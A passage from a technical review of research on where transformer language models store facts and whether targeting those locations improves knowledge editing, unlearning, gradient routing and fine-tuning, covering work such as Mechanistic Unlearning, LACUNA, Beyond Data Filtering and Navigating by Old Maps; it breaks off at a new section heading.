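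*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) later had some success by splitting GPT-2 small's weight matrices into simple rank-one parts instead of working with neurons. In the first MLP layer, two of these parts were active only for the name Kobe Bryant and one only for Tiger Woods. Suppressing them made the right sport much less likely and had little effect elsewhere. These results cover only two athletes, so it's hard to say whether the method would work for 1,500.

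### Finding lookup layers in newer models

Researchers can retrain a layer without understanding its neurons. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used the stages of recall to choose layers for editing and for unlearning, which means removing chosen information from a trained model. They suspected that output tracing tends to pick out the extraction components because these have a large and direct effect on the answer. Editing those components could leave the old sport in the residual stream, and a differently worded question might still retrieve it.

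The researchers studied Google's Gemma-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and Llama-3-8B. Using 1,567 athletes, they trained a probe at each layer to identify the athlete's sport, and treated the layers where probe accuracy rose quickly as the lookup layers. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models. Unlike in Pythia, some attention heads after layer 2 also affected how the models represented the sport, but they edited only the MLP layers.

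Answers in CounterFact don't fall into three categories, so for that dataset the researchers used path patching twice. They first patched the direct route from each component to the output to identify the components that extract the answer. Then they patched the routes from each MLP layer to those components and selected the layers that changed the answer most by that route. This still measures an effect on the final answer, but unlike ordinary output tracing, it counts only the effect that passes through the extracting components.

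Causal tracing picked out some of the early lookup layers, especially in Gemma-2-9B, but in the other two models it mostly selected later ones. Attribution patching, a faster approximation of causal tracing, tended to select later layers in all three models.

### The same training in different places

For each choice of components, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned only those components and froze the rest. The training minimised

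$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{injection}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{SFT}}$$

The first term rewards the new, false answers, the second rewards correct answers about other subjects from the same dataset, and the third rewards good prediction of ordinary text. The constants weight these terms. The researchers tuned $\lambda_1$ and left the other two at 1.

They compared training the lookup layers with training components chosen by output tracing, random components, random MLP layers, all MLP layers, and the whole model. The lookup, traced and random sets contained about the same number of weights, so a difference in their results shouldn't come just from training fewer weights.

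The main experiment trained the model to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. The edits worked about equally well on the training prompt, whichever components were changed. When the model had to choose the sport from four options, edits at the lookup layers led every alternative by more than 40 per cent in how often it chose the new sport. No other edits carried over to multiple choice to any useful degree.

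The goal of a related experiment was to make the models forget which sport every basketball player plays. The table gives the percentage of correct answers afterwards. The first two columns of figures should be low and the others high.

| Components trained | Basketball players, original prompt | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
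| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All MLP layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

Training the components picked by either kind of output tracing did far worse on multiple choice than training the whole model, which uses no information about location. Training the lookup layers did better than training the whole model, but by a much smaller margin. When the researchers instead changed the sport of every athlete in a given sport, for example from basketball to golf, most choices of components performed about equally.

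The random controls are weaker than they look. Guo's group found that the best learning rate depended heavily on which components they trained, but they tuned it only for the lookup layers, the components chosen by causal tracing, and the whole model. For the random components, they reused the causal tracing rate. Training those components hardly made the model forget basketball, even on the original prompt, but this might be due to the learning rate rather than the location.

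On CounterFact, with 16 or 64 facts, edits at the lookup layers again carried over best to multiple-choice questions and disturbed similar facts slightly less. They usually did best on paraphrases too, although edits to random components did better when the researchers edited the facts in successive groups.

### Retraining on half the facts

A model that no longer gives an answer may still have the information in its weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test for this. They retrain the model on some of the unlearned facts and test it on the others. The facts have to be independent, so that learning some doesn't help the model guess the others. Knowing when another event happened, for instance, doesn't reveal whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the model gets the other facts right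 again, it must have kept them, and retraining only undid whatever was hiding them.

They report the result as

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

with both accuracies measured on the second group. Working mainly with Llama 3 8B, they retrained on 628 facts and tested on 157. For facts that the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every unlearning method they tried, as long as the method had left the model's other abilities mostly intact. Those methods had hidden the facts much more than they had removed them.

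Guo and colleagues applied the test to their edited athletes by retraining the model on the true sports of half of them. For the other half, the model then gave the original sport up to 63 per cent of the time after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20 per cent after edits at the lookup layers. Guessing among three sports would be right about a third of the time, so a score of 20 per cent probably means that the model was still giving many of the edited answers.

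However, the paper's appendix describes training the whole model, all MLP layers or either random choice as "competitive" on this test. So the large difference is between training the lookup layers and training the parts picked by output tracing. The experiment is not good evidence that training the lookup layers makes facts harder to recover than training without localisation does.

The test was of little use on the other tasks. After an edit that changed the sport of every player in one sport to golf, retraining on half the players fully restored the correct answers for the rest, whichever components had been edited, because the model could learn the general rule that these players don't play golf. On CounterFact, retraining recovered at most 7 per cent, whichever components had been edited.

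The researchers also tested the edited models with probes trained on athletes they had not edited. After edits guided by output tracing, the probes could still detect the original sport in early layers with close to 100 per cent accuracy. They detected it least often after edits at the lookup layers. This supports the idea that these edits changed the lookup itself, but the test somewhat favours those layers because the researchers chose them by where a probe starts to detect the sport. In Gemma-2-9B, training the whole model did about as well as editing the lookup layers.

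Guo's group give another reason to think that output tracing targets extraction. They trained each method to switch off about 6 million weights and counted where those weights were. With causal tracing, the method switched off 0.15 per cent of the weights in the extracting MLP layers and 0.13 per cent in the lookup layers. This difference is very small, so it is weak evidence for the claim.

### Does this overturn the GPT-J result?

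Guo and colleagues found, as Hase's group had in GPT-J, that output tracing was a poor guide to where to edit their models, and that an edit almost anywhere can succeed on the original prompt. But they also found that some places are much better than others if the edit has to still work when the prompt's format changes.

But the two studies address different questions. Hase's group asked whether a fact's location predicts the best layer for editing it. Guo's group chose one set of layers for all the athletes, and didn't check whether athletes whose sport appears in layer 3 are easier to edit there than in layer 6. The lookup stage as a whole could well be a good place to edit even if locating each fact within it is useless. MEMIT had already edited layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, which were chosen by causal tracing and are close to the lookup layers of Gemma and Llama.

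The case for using this method in practice is also limited. A person had to inspect probe curves and patching results to choose the layers. Apart from the whole-sport edits, the researchers changed at most 64 facts in a model, although MEMIT could already edit thousands. Guo and colleagues compared fine-tuning different parts of the model, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning the lookup layers works better than ROME or MEMIT.

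### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No other group seems to have repeated the athlete experiment, but the closest later test also found that location matters. In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) studied models that accept images as well as text. They fine-tuned the models on invented people, then tried to make the models forget some of those people without using any examples of what to keep.

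The researchers first checked that the MLP layers store the information by copying weights from the fine-tuned model into the original, which had not been trained on facts about these people. Copying only the MLP weights gave about 80 per cent of the improvement from copying both MLP and attention weights, while copying only the attention weights gave 58 per cent. They then ranked the MLP layers by causal tracing and applied the same unlearning method to different sets of layers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table shows the percentage of facts the model still got right.

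| Layers trained | People to forget | People to keep |
|---|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | 84.0 | 83.4 |
| Whole language model | 60.0 | 73.5 |
| MLP layers ranked highest | 50.0 | 76.8 |
| MLP layers ranked in the middle | 66.0 | 72.3 |
| MLP layers ranked lowest | 16.0 | 17.2 |
| Random MLP layers | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Attention layers with a strong tracing effect | 74.0 | 76.5 |

Training the highest-ranked layers worked better on both counts than training the whole model. That comparison matters most for judging the value of localisation. Training the lowest-ranked or random layers wrecked the model. The poor result for the attention layers also fits the distinction between lookup and extraction, because those layers were gathering information at the end of the prompt.

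But Ko and colleagues used causal tracing, which Guo's group had judged inadequate, to find their good layers. They ranked MLP layers by their effect at the image of the person, where the model has to identify who it is, and this may be why they arrived at lookup layers. So causal tracing may be adequate if researchers look at the right tokens and exclude attention.

Their full method was also the most resistant to relearning. After an attacker retrained the model on some of the forgotten people, accuracy on the others rose by an average of 2.3 points, compared with 8.7 when the same basic unlearning method had trained the whole model. But the full method also trained the model to keep describing clothes and backgrounds correctly, so the result can't be attributed to location alone. The facts also came from fine-tuning. According to Deeb and Roger, relearning tests on such facts may make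 unlearning look more robust than it is for facts from the original training. *LACUNA* (2026) also plants its facts, but in weights chosen in advance.

Other unlearning studies mostly suggest that the last layers are a poor choice to change. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) got poor results from training only the last two layers, even though the gradients there were large. *KUDA* (2026) found a better balance between forgetting and general ability in layers where tracing showed a strong effect from the MLP than in layers where it showed a strong effect from attention. *TULIP* (2026) chooses a layer for each input and avoids the later layers that turn the model's internal state into words. This improved every existing method the researchers combined it with, although they ran each comparison only once. The improvement may have come mainly from avoiding the late layers rather than from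 matching layers to inputs.

*Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), an entry in an unlearning competition, reached a different conclusion. It found that unlearning in the middle layers gave the best balance between forgetting and keeping other knowledge. But unlearning in later layers made it much harder to tell whether a text had been in the training data, so the entrants preferred those layers. The best layers to edit therefore depend partly on what the unlearning is supposed to prevent.

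The lookup layers may also not be the only source of a fact. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that models recall a fact through several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) copied weights from a fine-tuned model into the original at chosen token positions and found that newly learned facts could reach the answer through the names in the prompt or through the final token. An edit that changes only the lookup at the name might leave the route through the final token intact.

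The recipe may not work on Qwen-based models either, since they seem to rely more on early attention. Guo's group tested only Gemma and Llama, and Llama follows the same pattern as GPT, according to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* Ko's group got good results from MLP layers in a Qwen model, but the only attention layers they tried were those that gather information at the end of the prompt, not the early ones that seem to matter most in Qwen.

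## LACUNA and facts stored in weights chosen in advance

The conflicting results of Guo's and Ko's groups on causal tracing are hard to reconcile because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given fact. Researchers can check whether two localisation methods pick the same weights, but agreement proves little, since both could be wrong in the same way. *LACUNA*, a July 2026 testbed for unlearning methods, points out that such a check is circular.

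Researchers can get around this by choosing the weights before the model learns the fact. They invent people, so that the model can't already know about them, and train it on texts about those people while letting only the chosen weights change. They can then compare these weights with the ones a method picks.

### Training the right weights and the wrong ones

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used planted facts to test whether unlearning works better when it changes the weights that hold the facts. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. The models had to forget a tenth of these and keep the rest.

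The researchers first tried three existing localisation methods on models that had learned everything in the ordinary way. Each method ranked the value vectors in the MLP layers by their relevance to the facts, and the researchers then applied unlearning to the top 10 per cent. A random 10 per cent gave a better balance between forgetting and keeping in both models. The localisation methods might simply have picked the wrong vectors, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which they knew the right ones:

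1. They trained all the model's weights on the facts to keep. The result is what perfect unlearning should produce, since this model has never seen the other facts.
2. They picked 10 per cent of the value vectors at random and trained only those on the facts to forget.
3. They applied unlearning either to those same vectors or to an equally large random set from the rest of the model.

The researchers tried four unlearning methods. WGA lowers the probability of the old answers, NPO treats them as negative examples, DPO trains the model to prefer a reply such as "I don't know", and RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of the questions. The researchers measured how much of an answer they had to supply before the model could complete the rest. They repeated this at many strengths of unlearning, plotted what the model kept against what it forgot, and used the area under the curve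 as the score, with higher scores being better.

| Unlearning method | Llama 3.1, other vectors | Llama 3.1, true vectors | OLMo 2, other vectors | OLMo 2, true vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

Training the true vectors instead of the wrong ones made no significant difference. Five random seeds are too few to rule out a small benefit, but the largest gap between two averages was 0.007, and the wrong vectors did better in half of the comparisons. A test on invented personal records, such as phone numbers, gave the same result.

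All four methods work indirectly, by changing the model's answers or one layer's activations, so perhaps they make poor use of a good location. Lee and colleagues therefore also trained the vectors to make every MLP layer's output match its output in the model from step 1. The wrong vectors could reproduce those outputs about as well as the true ones.

This is a cleaner experiment than the GPT-J study because the facts' location is known. But LACUNA didn't retrain the unlearned models to see whether the facts came back. Unlearning in the wrong place might hide a fact just as well but leave it easier to recover.

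### A model with two weights

A model with only two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows both how planting works and why the wrong weights might hide a fact. Both weights start at zero. The model outputs $a+b$, and the fact it should learn is that the output is 1. Training reduces the error $\frac{1}{2}(1-a-b)^2$, and the gradient for each weight is $-(1-a-b)$, which is $-1$ at the start. With a learning rate of 0.5, one ordinary step raises both weights to 0.5, and the model has learned the fact.

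Gradient masking sets some of the gradients to zero before the step. In general the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(m \odot \nabla L)$$

where $\theta$ contains the weights, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\nabla L$ the gradient, and $m$ has a 1 for every weight that may change and a 0 for every other ($\odot$ multiplies entry by entry). If $m$ allows only $b$ to change, $a$ stays at 0 while $b$ goes to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on towards 1. The model still uses both weights to compute its output, but it can learn this fact only in $b$. Setting $b$ to zero then removes the fact completely, whereas after ordinary training it would have left half of it in $a$.

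Suppose someone tries to unlearn the planted fact by training only $a$. The weight $a$ falls to $-1$ and the output returns to 0, so the fact appears to be gone. But $b$ is still 1, so any later training that moves $a$ back towards zero will bring the fact back. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens in a network with billions of weights.

### LACUNA's 1,200 invented people

*LACUNA* applies gradient masking to OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. It divides 1,200 synthetic people from an existing collection into six groups and assigns each group its own random 5 per cent of the maskable weights. The maskable weights are all those outside the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two transformer blocks. Each group's weights are individual numbers scattered across the network.

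They then continued the models' pretraining on a mixture of 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text, 1.4 billion tokens about the invented people, and 2 billion tokens of questions and answers about them. Text about an invented person changed only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text changed all the weights. The models did about as well on general benchmarks as before, but they memorised fewer personal details than models trained without masks.

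The models had to forget details of people in three of the groups and keep those of people in the other three, so the information to forget was in 15 per cent of the maskable weights. For each of four kinds of detail (email address, phone number, birth city and driver's licence), the developers selected 100 people to forget and 100 to keep, choosing only people whose details the models had memorised.

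To measure precision, they give every weight a score for how much an unlearning method changed it. The precision is the probability that a random weight from the 15 per cent has a higher score than a random weight from elsewhere:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{in}} > s_{\text{out}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{in}} = s_{\text{out}})$$

A method that ignores location gets 0.5 and a perfectly targeted one gets 1. The developers also tried scores that measure whether a weight moved back towards the value it had before the facts were planted, or changed more than it did in a model without planted facts. For each method, they reported the score that made it look most precise.

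LACUNA tested three existing methods and a fourth, OracleGrad, that is given the true location of the facts. AlphaEdit changes a few MLP layers and MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to train, so both use location. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, trains the whole model and is the baseline that doesn't use location. OracleGrad changes only the weights that hold the facts to forget. It raises the model's error on those facts and lowers its error on the facts to keep. The table shows the results for email addresses. The "forget" and "keep" columns give the percentage of tokens in the true answers that the model still predicted correctly.

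| Method | 1B: forget | 1B: keep | 1B: precision | 7B: forget | 7B: keep | 7B: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | 0.500 | 37.1 | 69.2 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | 0.500 | 1.6 | 100.0 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | 0.515 | 9.8 | 100.0 | 0.512 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 | 0.911 |

OracleGrad made the smaller model forget the most, and the model lost nothing it should have kept. In the larger model, SimNPO lowered the MMLU score by 28.8 points, compared with 1.5 for OracleGrad. After further training on other people's details, the models treated with OracleGrad also leaked the fewest forgotten email addresses, but SimNPO did equally well on phone numbers and driver's licences.

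LACUNA concludes that a simple gradient method can outperform the best existing ones when given the true location of the facts. The results are good, but the experiment doesn't show that targeting this location produced them, because it has no control that applies the same method to a random 15 per cent of the weights. Lee and colleagues ran this kind of control but didn't test whether the facts came back. Nobody seems to have combined the two experiments to test whether unlearning in the right place makes facts harder to recover.

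MemFlex in the 7B model is a partial counterexample in LACUNA's results. With a precision of exactly 0.5, it predicted the same share of tokens as OracleGrad, both for the addresses to forget and for those to keep. It did much worse in other ways. It gave the right answers it kept with almost no confidence, and many forgotten addresses came back after further training.

Another problem is that the details to forget and the details to keep are always of different kinds in LACUNA, because some methods did badly when they were of the same kind. For example, a model that had to forget some people's email addresses never had to keep anyone else's. A method could therefore score well by making the model bad at email addresses in general.

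### Could any method have found these weights?

AlphaEdit and MemFlex had low precision scores, but LACUNA's design made higher ones almost impossible. The weights chosen to hold the facts to forget are spread evenly over the network and make up about 15 per cent of every maskable matrix. A method that selects whole layers or modules therefore gets about the same proportion of these weights whichever ones it selects. Its score can't show whether it would choose the right layer for a fact that a model had learned naturally. AlphaEdit also used layers that earlier work had recommended, so its score doesn't test causal tracing either.

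LACUNA also tested masks of whole neurons and attention heads, and the models memorised the facts about as well as they did with scattered weights. It uses scattered weights because these require no assumptions about the architecture. Masks of whole neurons would have tested the existing methods more fairly.

It is also doubtful whether facts planted in random weights resemble facts learned naturally. Ordinary training can change any weights that reduce the error, and research on fact lookup suggests that early and middle MLP layers end up doing much of it. LACUNA's masks force the model to spread each fact over every matrix outside the last two blocks, including the attention matrices. Lee and colleagues planted their facts only in MLP layers, but they too concede that their findings may not apply to models that learned with all their weights. They chose to train 10 per cent of the vectors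 partly because that worked about as well as training everything.

The models learned the planted facts, which suggests that they are fairly flexible about where facts go, as Hase's group suspected. But with masks of 1 or 2 per cent, neither OLMo model memorised enough to be useful. Even 5 per cent of the 7B model is roughly 300 million weights, which is a lot of space for facts about 200 people. The planted facts may therefore be much more diffuse than natural ones, or natural ones may be diffuse too. LACUNA can't be used to tell which, and its developers accept that ordinary models may not store memories in a very localised way. They suggest that it may be better to confine sensitive training data to particular weights from the start.

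### Gradient routing

Several groups have tried exactly that, using planting as a way to build models from which information is easy to remove. The idea comes from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*. Their masks usually apply to activations rather than to individual weights. If a layer produces the activations $x$, they replace them with

$$x' = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot \text{stop}(x)$$

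where $\text{stop}$ tells the training software to treat its argument as a constant. The two parts add up to $x$, so the model's output doesn't change. But when training works backwards from the error, the gradient passes only through the activations where $m$ is 1, so a given text can teach the model only through those activations.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a 303-million-parameter model and routed every occurrence of the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream in its middle layers. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They call this absorption. In their explanation, routing creates a feature in the chosen place and the model also uses it for related text, which leaves little error to make the model learn the same thing elsewhere.

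Absorption could give routing an advantage over the baseline of removing unwanted texts before training, which doesn't use location. A filter has to find every unwanted text, because the model learns normally from any it misses. With routing, the chosen weights may absorb much of what the model learns from the missed texts.

Cloud and colleagues tested this on a small model trained on children's stories, trying to remove what it had learned from stories about forests and trees. When they labelled only some of those stories, routing removed more than filtering did. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, especially when they routed more data. In a larger model, they routed 20 words related to virology to a few neurons and then deleted the neurons. At first, the deletion made the model worse at ordinary text than at virology, and they had to repair it with a little further training.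 After the repair and some retraining on virology, prediction error was still up by 0.182 on virology and 0.032 on ordinary text. They warn that the results depend heavily on which data they route and where.

### Comparing planting with filtering

The most careful comparison with filtering is probably by Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for it. During training they treated three kinds of text differently:

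- Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights.
- For a random tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off, so that the model learned to manage without them.
- All remaining articles trained the whole model in the ordinary way.

At the end they set the reserved weights to zero. Their method computes all the gradients normally, then discards the ones for weights that should not change. The original routing instead blocks the gradient at the activations, which also distorts what earlier layers learn.

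They compared this with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. In the table, a figure of 38 means that an ordinary model would have reached the same level with 38 per cent less compute, and a negative figure means that the model did better than the ordinary one. The figure for biology should be high and the others low.

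| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| Reserved weights | 99 | 38 | 5 |

For any given level of other knowledge, the model with reserved weights knew less biology than the filtered models, so Shilov and colleagues argue that reserving weights gives a better trade-off than filtering. But the weak filter looks like a good choice here. It removed nearly as much biology and did far less harm to knowledge of related subjects. It also improved general knowledge, because the model was trained on other articles in the time saved, whereas reserving weights slowed the learning of general knowledge by 5 or 6 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that filtering might be practical in this setting, but they reply that much larger models could learn a lot from the few texts that a filter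 misses.

They have good evidence that reserved weights help with texts that the labelling missed. In a separate experiment with English and Spanish stories, they tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model and deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled amount. More Spanish leaked into the remaining weights in smaller models, so the method may work better in larger ones, although 64 million parameters is tiny by current standards.

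The removal also seems harder to reverse than ordinary unlearning. When the researchers retrained the Wikipedia models on biology, a model that had unlearned it with RMU recovered after 50 steps. The model with reserved weights needed 350, the same as the strictly filtered model and slightly more than the weakly filtered one.

One drawback is that the model never learned biology well. Even before the deletion, its biology was at a level that an ordinary model would reach with 85 per cent less compute. This would be a serious problem for a developer who wanted to give trusted biologists the complete model and everyone else the reduced one. When biology articles could also change some of the shared weights, the figure fell to 30 per cent, and deleting the reserved weights still raised it to 88 per cent.

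*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) presents a method for this purpose. The method adds a small removable module for each sensitive subject, such as virology or nuclear physics. Texts on that subject always train its module but only sometimes train the rest of the model. One training run can then replace several runs on differently filtered data. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module gave results close to those of filtering. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu et al., 2026) extends routing from knowledge to unwanted behaviour, in models of up to 32 billion parameters.

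### Six million removable articles

Reserving separate weights for every subject works for a handful of subjects but not for millions of documents. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) found a way for documents to share weights. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles and could later switch off any one of them.

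Each MLP layer in their model has 500 shared neurons, which are always active, and a pool of 8,000 others, called sinks. An article's title seeds a random number generator that picks which 100 sinks are active while the model processes that article. Two articles share only 1.25 sinks on average, so the model can keep the articles fairly separate even though each sink serves about 75,000 of them.

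This method lets the shared neurons learn from every article, without masking their gradients. The separation comes from interference. If only one article mentions a fact, millions of other articles change the shared neurons between one reading of that article and the next, and they tend to overwrite the fact. Only about one article in 80 changes any given sink, so the fact survives there. Once the sinks predict the fact, little error remains for the shared neurons to learn it from. When many articles mention a fact, they keep reinforcing it in the shared neurons, so it ends up there.

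The researchers removed an article by running the model with the sinks of the most similar other article. They compared the result with the best possible baseline, a model retrained without the article. Switching the article off removed the facts that the retrained model lacked and kept those it had learned elsewhere or could infer. Two conventional unlearning methods damaged related facts about as fast as the ones they were meant to remove. In another experiment, the Harry Potter books were one of about 5,000 sources. Without the books' sinks, the model relearned the books about as slowly as a model never trained on them.

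The sinks seem to do little harm to general performance. The model with sinks averaged 0.560 on four general benchmarks, and an ordinary model of the same size averaged 0.555. Both scores are low, so the result is weak evidence about how sinks would affect a stronger model.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers specified the right article in each test, whereas a model in real use would need a way to identify which sinks to use for a question. The tests also only switched articles off, which left the information in the weights. Deleting it permanently would mean zeroing neurons that other articles also use. Ghosal and colleagues note that developers have to decide in advance what counts as a source, because they can't later remove anything that cuts across those divisions. Switching off an article that contains an error also doesn't teach the model the right answer.

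### Unlearning in models that keep subjects apart

Planting facts in chosen weights may help even when the unlearning method doesn't use their location. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six models on Wikipedia, using Shilov's method for 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the training steps. They left the reserved weights in place. Models trained with the method for more steps had internal representations of biology that differed more from those of other subjects.

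They then removed biology from all six models using WGA, RMU and a third method, WDR, which moves the weights as far as possible from their old values while training on the text to keep. None of the methods received information about the reserved weights. With WGA and RMU, the models that kept biology most separate lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the ordinary model for the same amount of forgetting. With WDR, the loss was only about 1.3 times smaller, and the error ranges overlapped. RMU did so little damage to the ordinary model that a fourfold reduction hardly matters in practice.

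This is the first experiment to vary the separation in the model while keeping the data and the unlearning methods the same. Wybitul and colleagues take it as direct evidence that unlearning does more collateral damage when subjects share representations. However, they admit that their training may have changed other things about the models too. One is location, since Shilov's method concentrates biology in a few heads and neurons. The unlearning methods may have done less damage because biology was in a small part of the network, rather than because its representations were distinct.

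## Fine-tuning only the components located beforehand

Gradient masking can keep planted facts in chosen weights because researchers choose the weights before the model learns the facts. Someone adapting an existing model has to work with the arrangement that earlier training produced. Ordinary fine-tuning often makes such a model worse at things it could already do, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A popular remedy, known as locate-then-update, is to find the components that a task depends on and train only those.

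Fine-tuning only the located components is meant to teach a model something new without losing old abilities, since most of the weights don't change. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (2025), for example, finds the components that favour the right next token in maths problems and trains only those, for 50 steps. But the method assumes that the components that matter before training will still matter afterwards. If training would normally shift the task to other components, the method freezes the ones that need to change.

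### How circuits move during training

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Navigating by Old Maps*, using Mistral-7B, Llama-3 8B and 15 datasets. They fine-tuned the models on one task while also training them to keep an old ability, usually answering the science questions in OpenBookQA. At 20 points in each of ten passes through the data, they extracted the task's circuit, which is the set of components the task depends on and the connections between them. Each component is a single weight matrix in an attention head or an MLP layer.

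They measure each connection's effect, $I_{ij}$, by patching what component $i$ passes to component $j$, much as the Google DeepMind team did with the athletes, and recording how far the model's output changes. Circuit distance adds up how much these effects differ between the old weights $\theta$ and the new weights $\theta'$:

$$\text{CD} = \sum_{(i,j)} \left| I_{ij}(\theta) - I_{ij}(\theta') \right|$$

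Suppose a task depends on two connections, with effects of 0.8 and 0.1 before training and 0.2 and 0.7 afterwards. The distance is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and the task now depends mainly on the second connection. However, the distance also grows when training only strengthens a circuit. If effects of 0.4 and 0.1 both double, the distance is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, although the first connection still matters most.

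Circuit stability measures whether the circuit is well defined. The researchers extract the circuit separately from two random fifths of the data and check whether the connections rank in the same order both times. Circuit conflict measures how much two tasks require incompatible behavior from the same components. The researchers translate each circuit into logical conditions and count the conditions in the smallest set that can't all be true at once.

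Circuits moved in every task, even when the researchers trained only on examples the model already got right. The table shows how far they moved in Mistral-7B for two skills and two factual datasets, in the paper's normalised units. Induction means continuing a repeated pattern, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

| Task | Attention distance | MLP distance | Attention stability | MLP stability |
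|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| FEVER (facts) | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| zsRE (facts) | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Attention moved two to three times as far as the MLP layers, except in a task about choosing "he" or "she", where the MLP layers moved slightly further. The MLP layers moved least on factual tasks. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to locate facts, but the model may have changed less on facts partly because it learned less. Accuracy rose by 15 to 18 points on the factual datasets and by 24 to 34 on the skills.

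### Training with and without localisation

Chen and colleagues then compared training every component, training about 800 located components, and training the same number of random components with the same mix of attention and MLP. On arithmetic, training the located components worked clearly better than training everything, but no better than training the random ones. When they varied the number of components, accuracy stayed between 71 and 76 per cent with located components and between 72 and 75 per cent with random ones. The benefit therefore seems to have come from training fewer weights.

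This experiment provides little evidence about protecting old abilities. OpenBookQA questions have four options, and after the arithmetic training the models answered only 24 to 27 per cent correctly, about what guessing would give. The paper is also inconsistent about arithmetic, saying that accuracy never exceeded its starting level but elsewhere reporting a gain of 33 points from full training.

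Many papers on editing and unlearning report that location helps, which Chen's group call an "illusion of effectiveness". Those papers mostly study facts, which depend on MLP layers, so even out-of-date locations are still roughly right. To test this explanation, Chen's group made Mistral-7B unlearn either WMDP-Bio, a set of questions on hazardous biology, or induction. The first column of figures gives the percentage of wrong answers on the unlearned task, and higher is better in both columns.

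| Unlearned task | Components trained | Forgotten | OpenBookQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | All | 68.5 | 46.7 |
| WMDP-Bio | Random | 71.6 | 44.1 |
| WMDP-Bio | Located | 73.6 | 45.7 |
| Induction | All | 87.3 | 32.4 |
| Induction | Random | 95.2 | 35.9 |
| Induction | Located | 95.5 | 36.7 |

For biology, training the located components beat training random ones by 2.0 points on forgetting and 1.6 on the retained task. For induction, the differences were 0.3 and 0.8. The larger differences for biology fit the explanation, but even for facts the advantage is small, and training all components preserved OpenBookQA slightly better.

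However, the test may understate the value of location for facts. WMDP-Bio questions have four options, so a model that had forgotten everything would still get only about 75 per cent wrong, and 73.6 per cent is already close to that limit. The random control is also strong. The models have only 64 MLP matrices in this scheme, two for each of 32 layers, and the circuits for FEVER and zsRE included 41 and 56 per cent of them. If the biology circuit is similar, a random choice of the same size would include about half of the right MLP matrices.

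The distances give some further support to localisation for facts. Freezing components made the biology circuit move more than in unrestricted training, but the MLP part moved less with located components (0.74) than with random ones (0.96). For induction, the located components had no such advantage.

### Choosing memory slots for each batch

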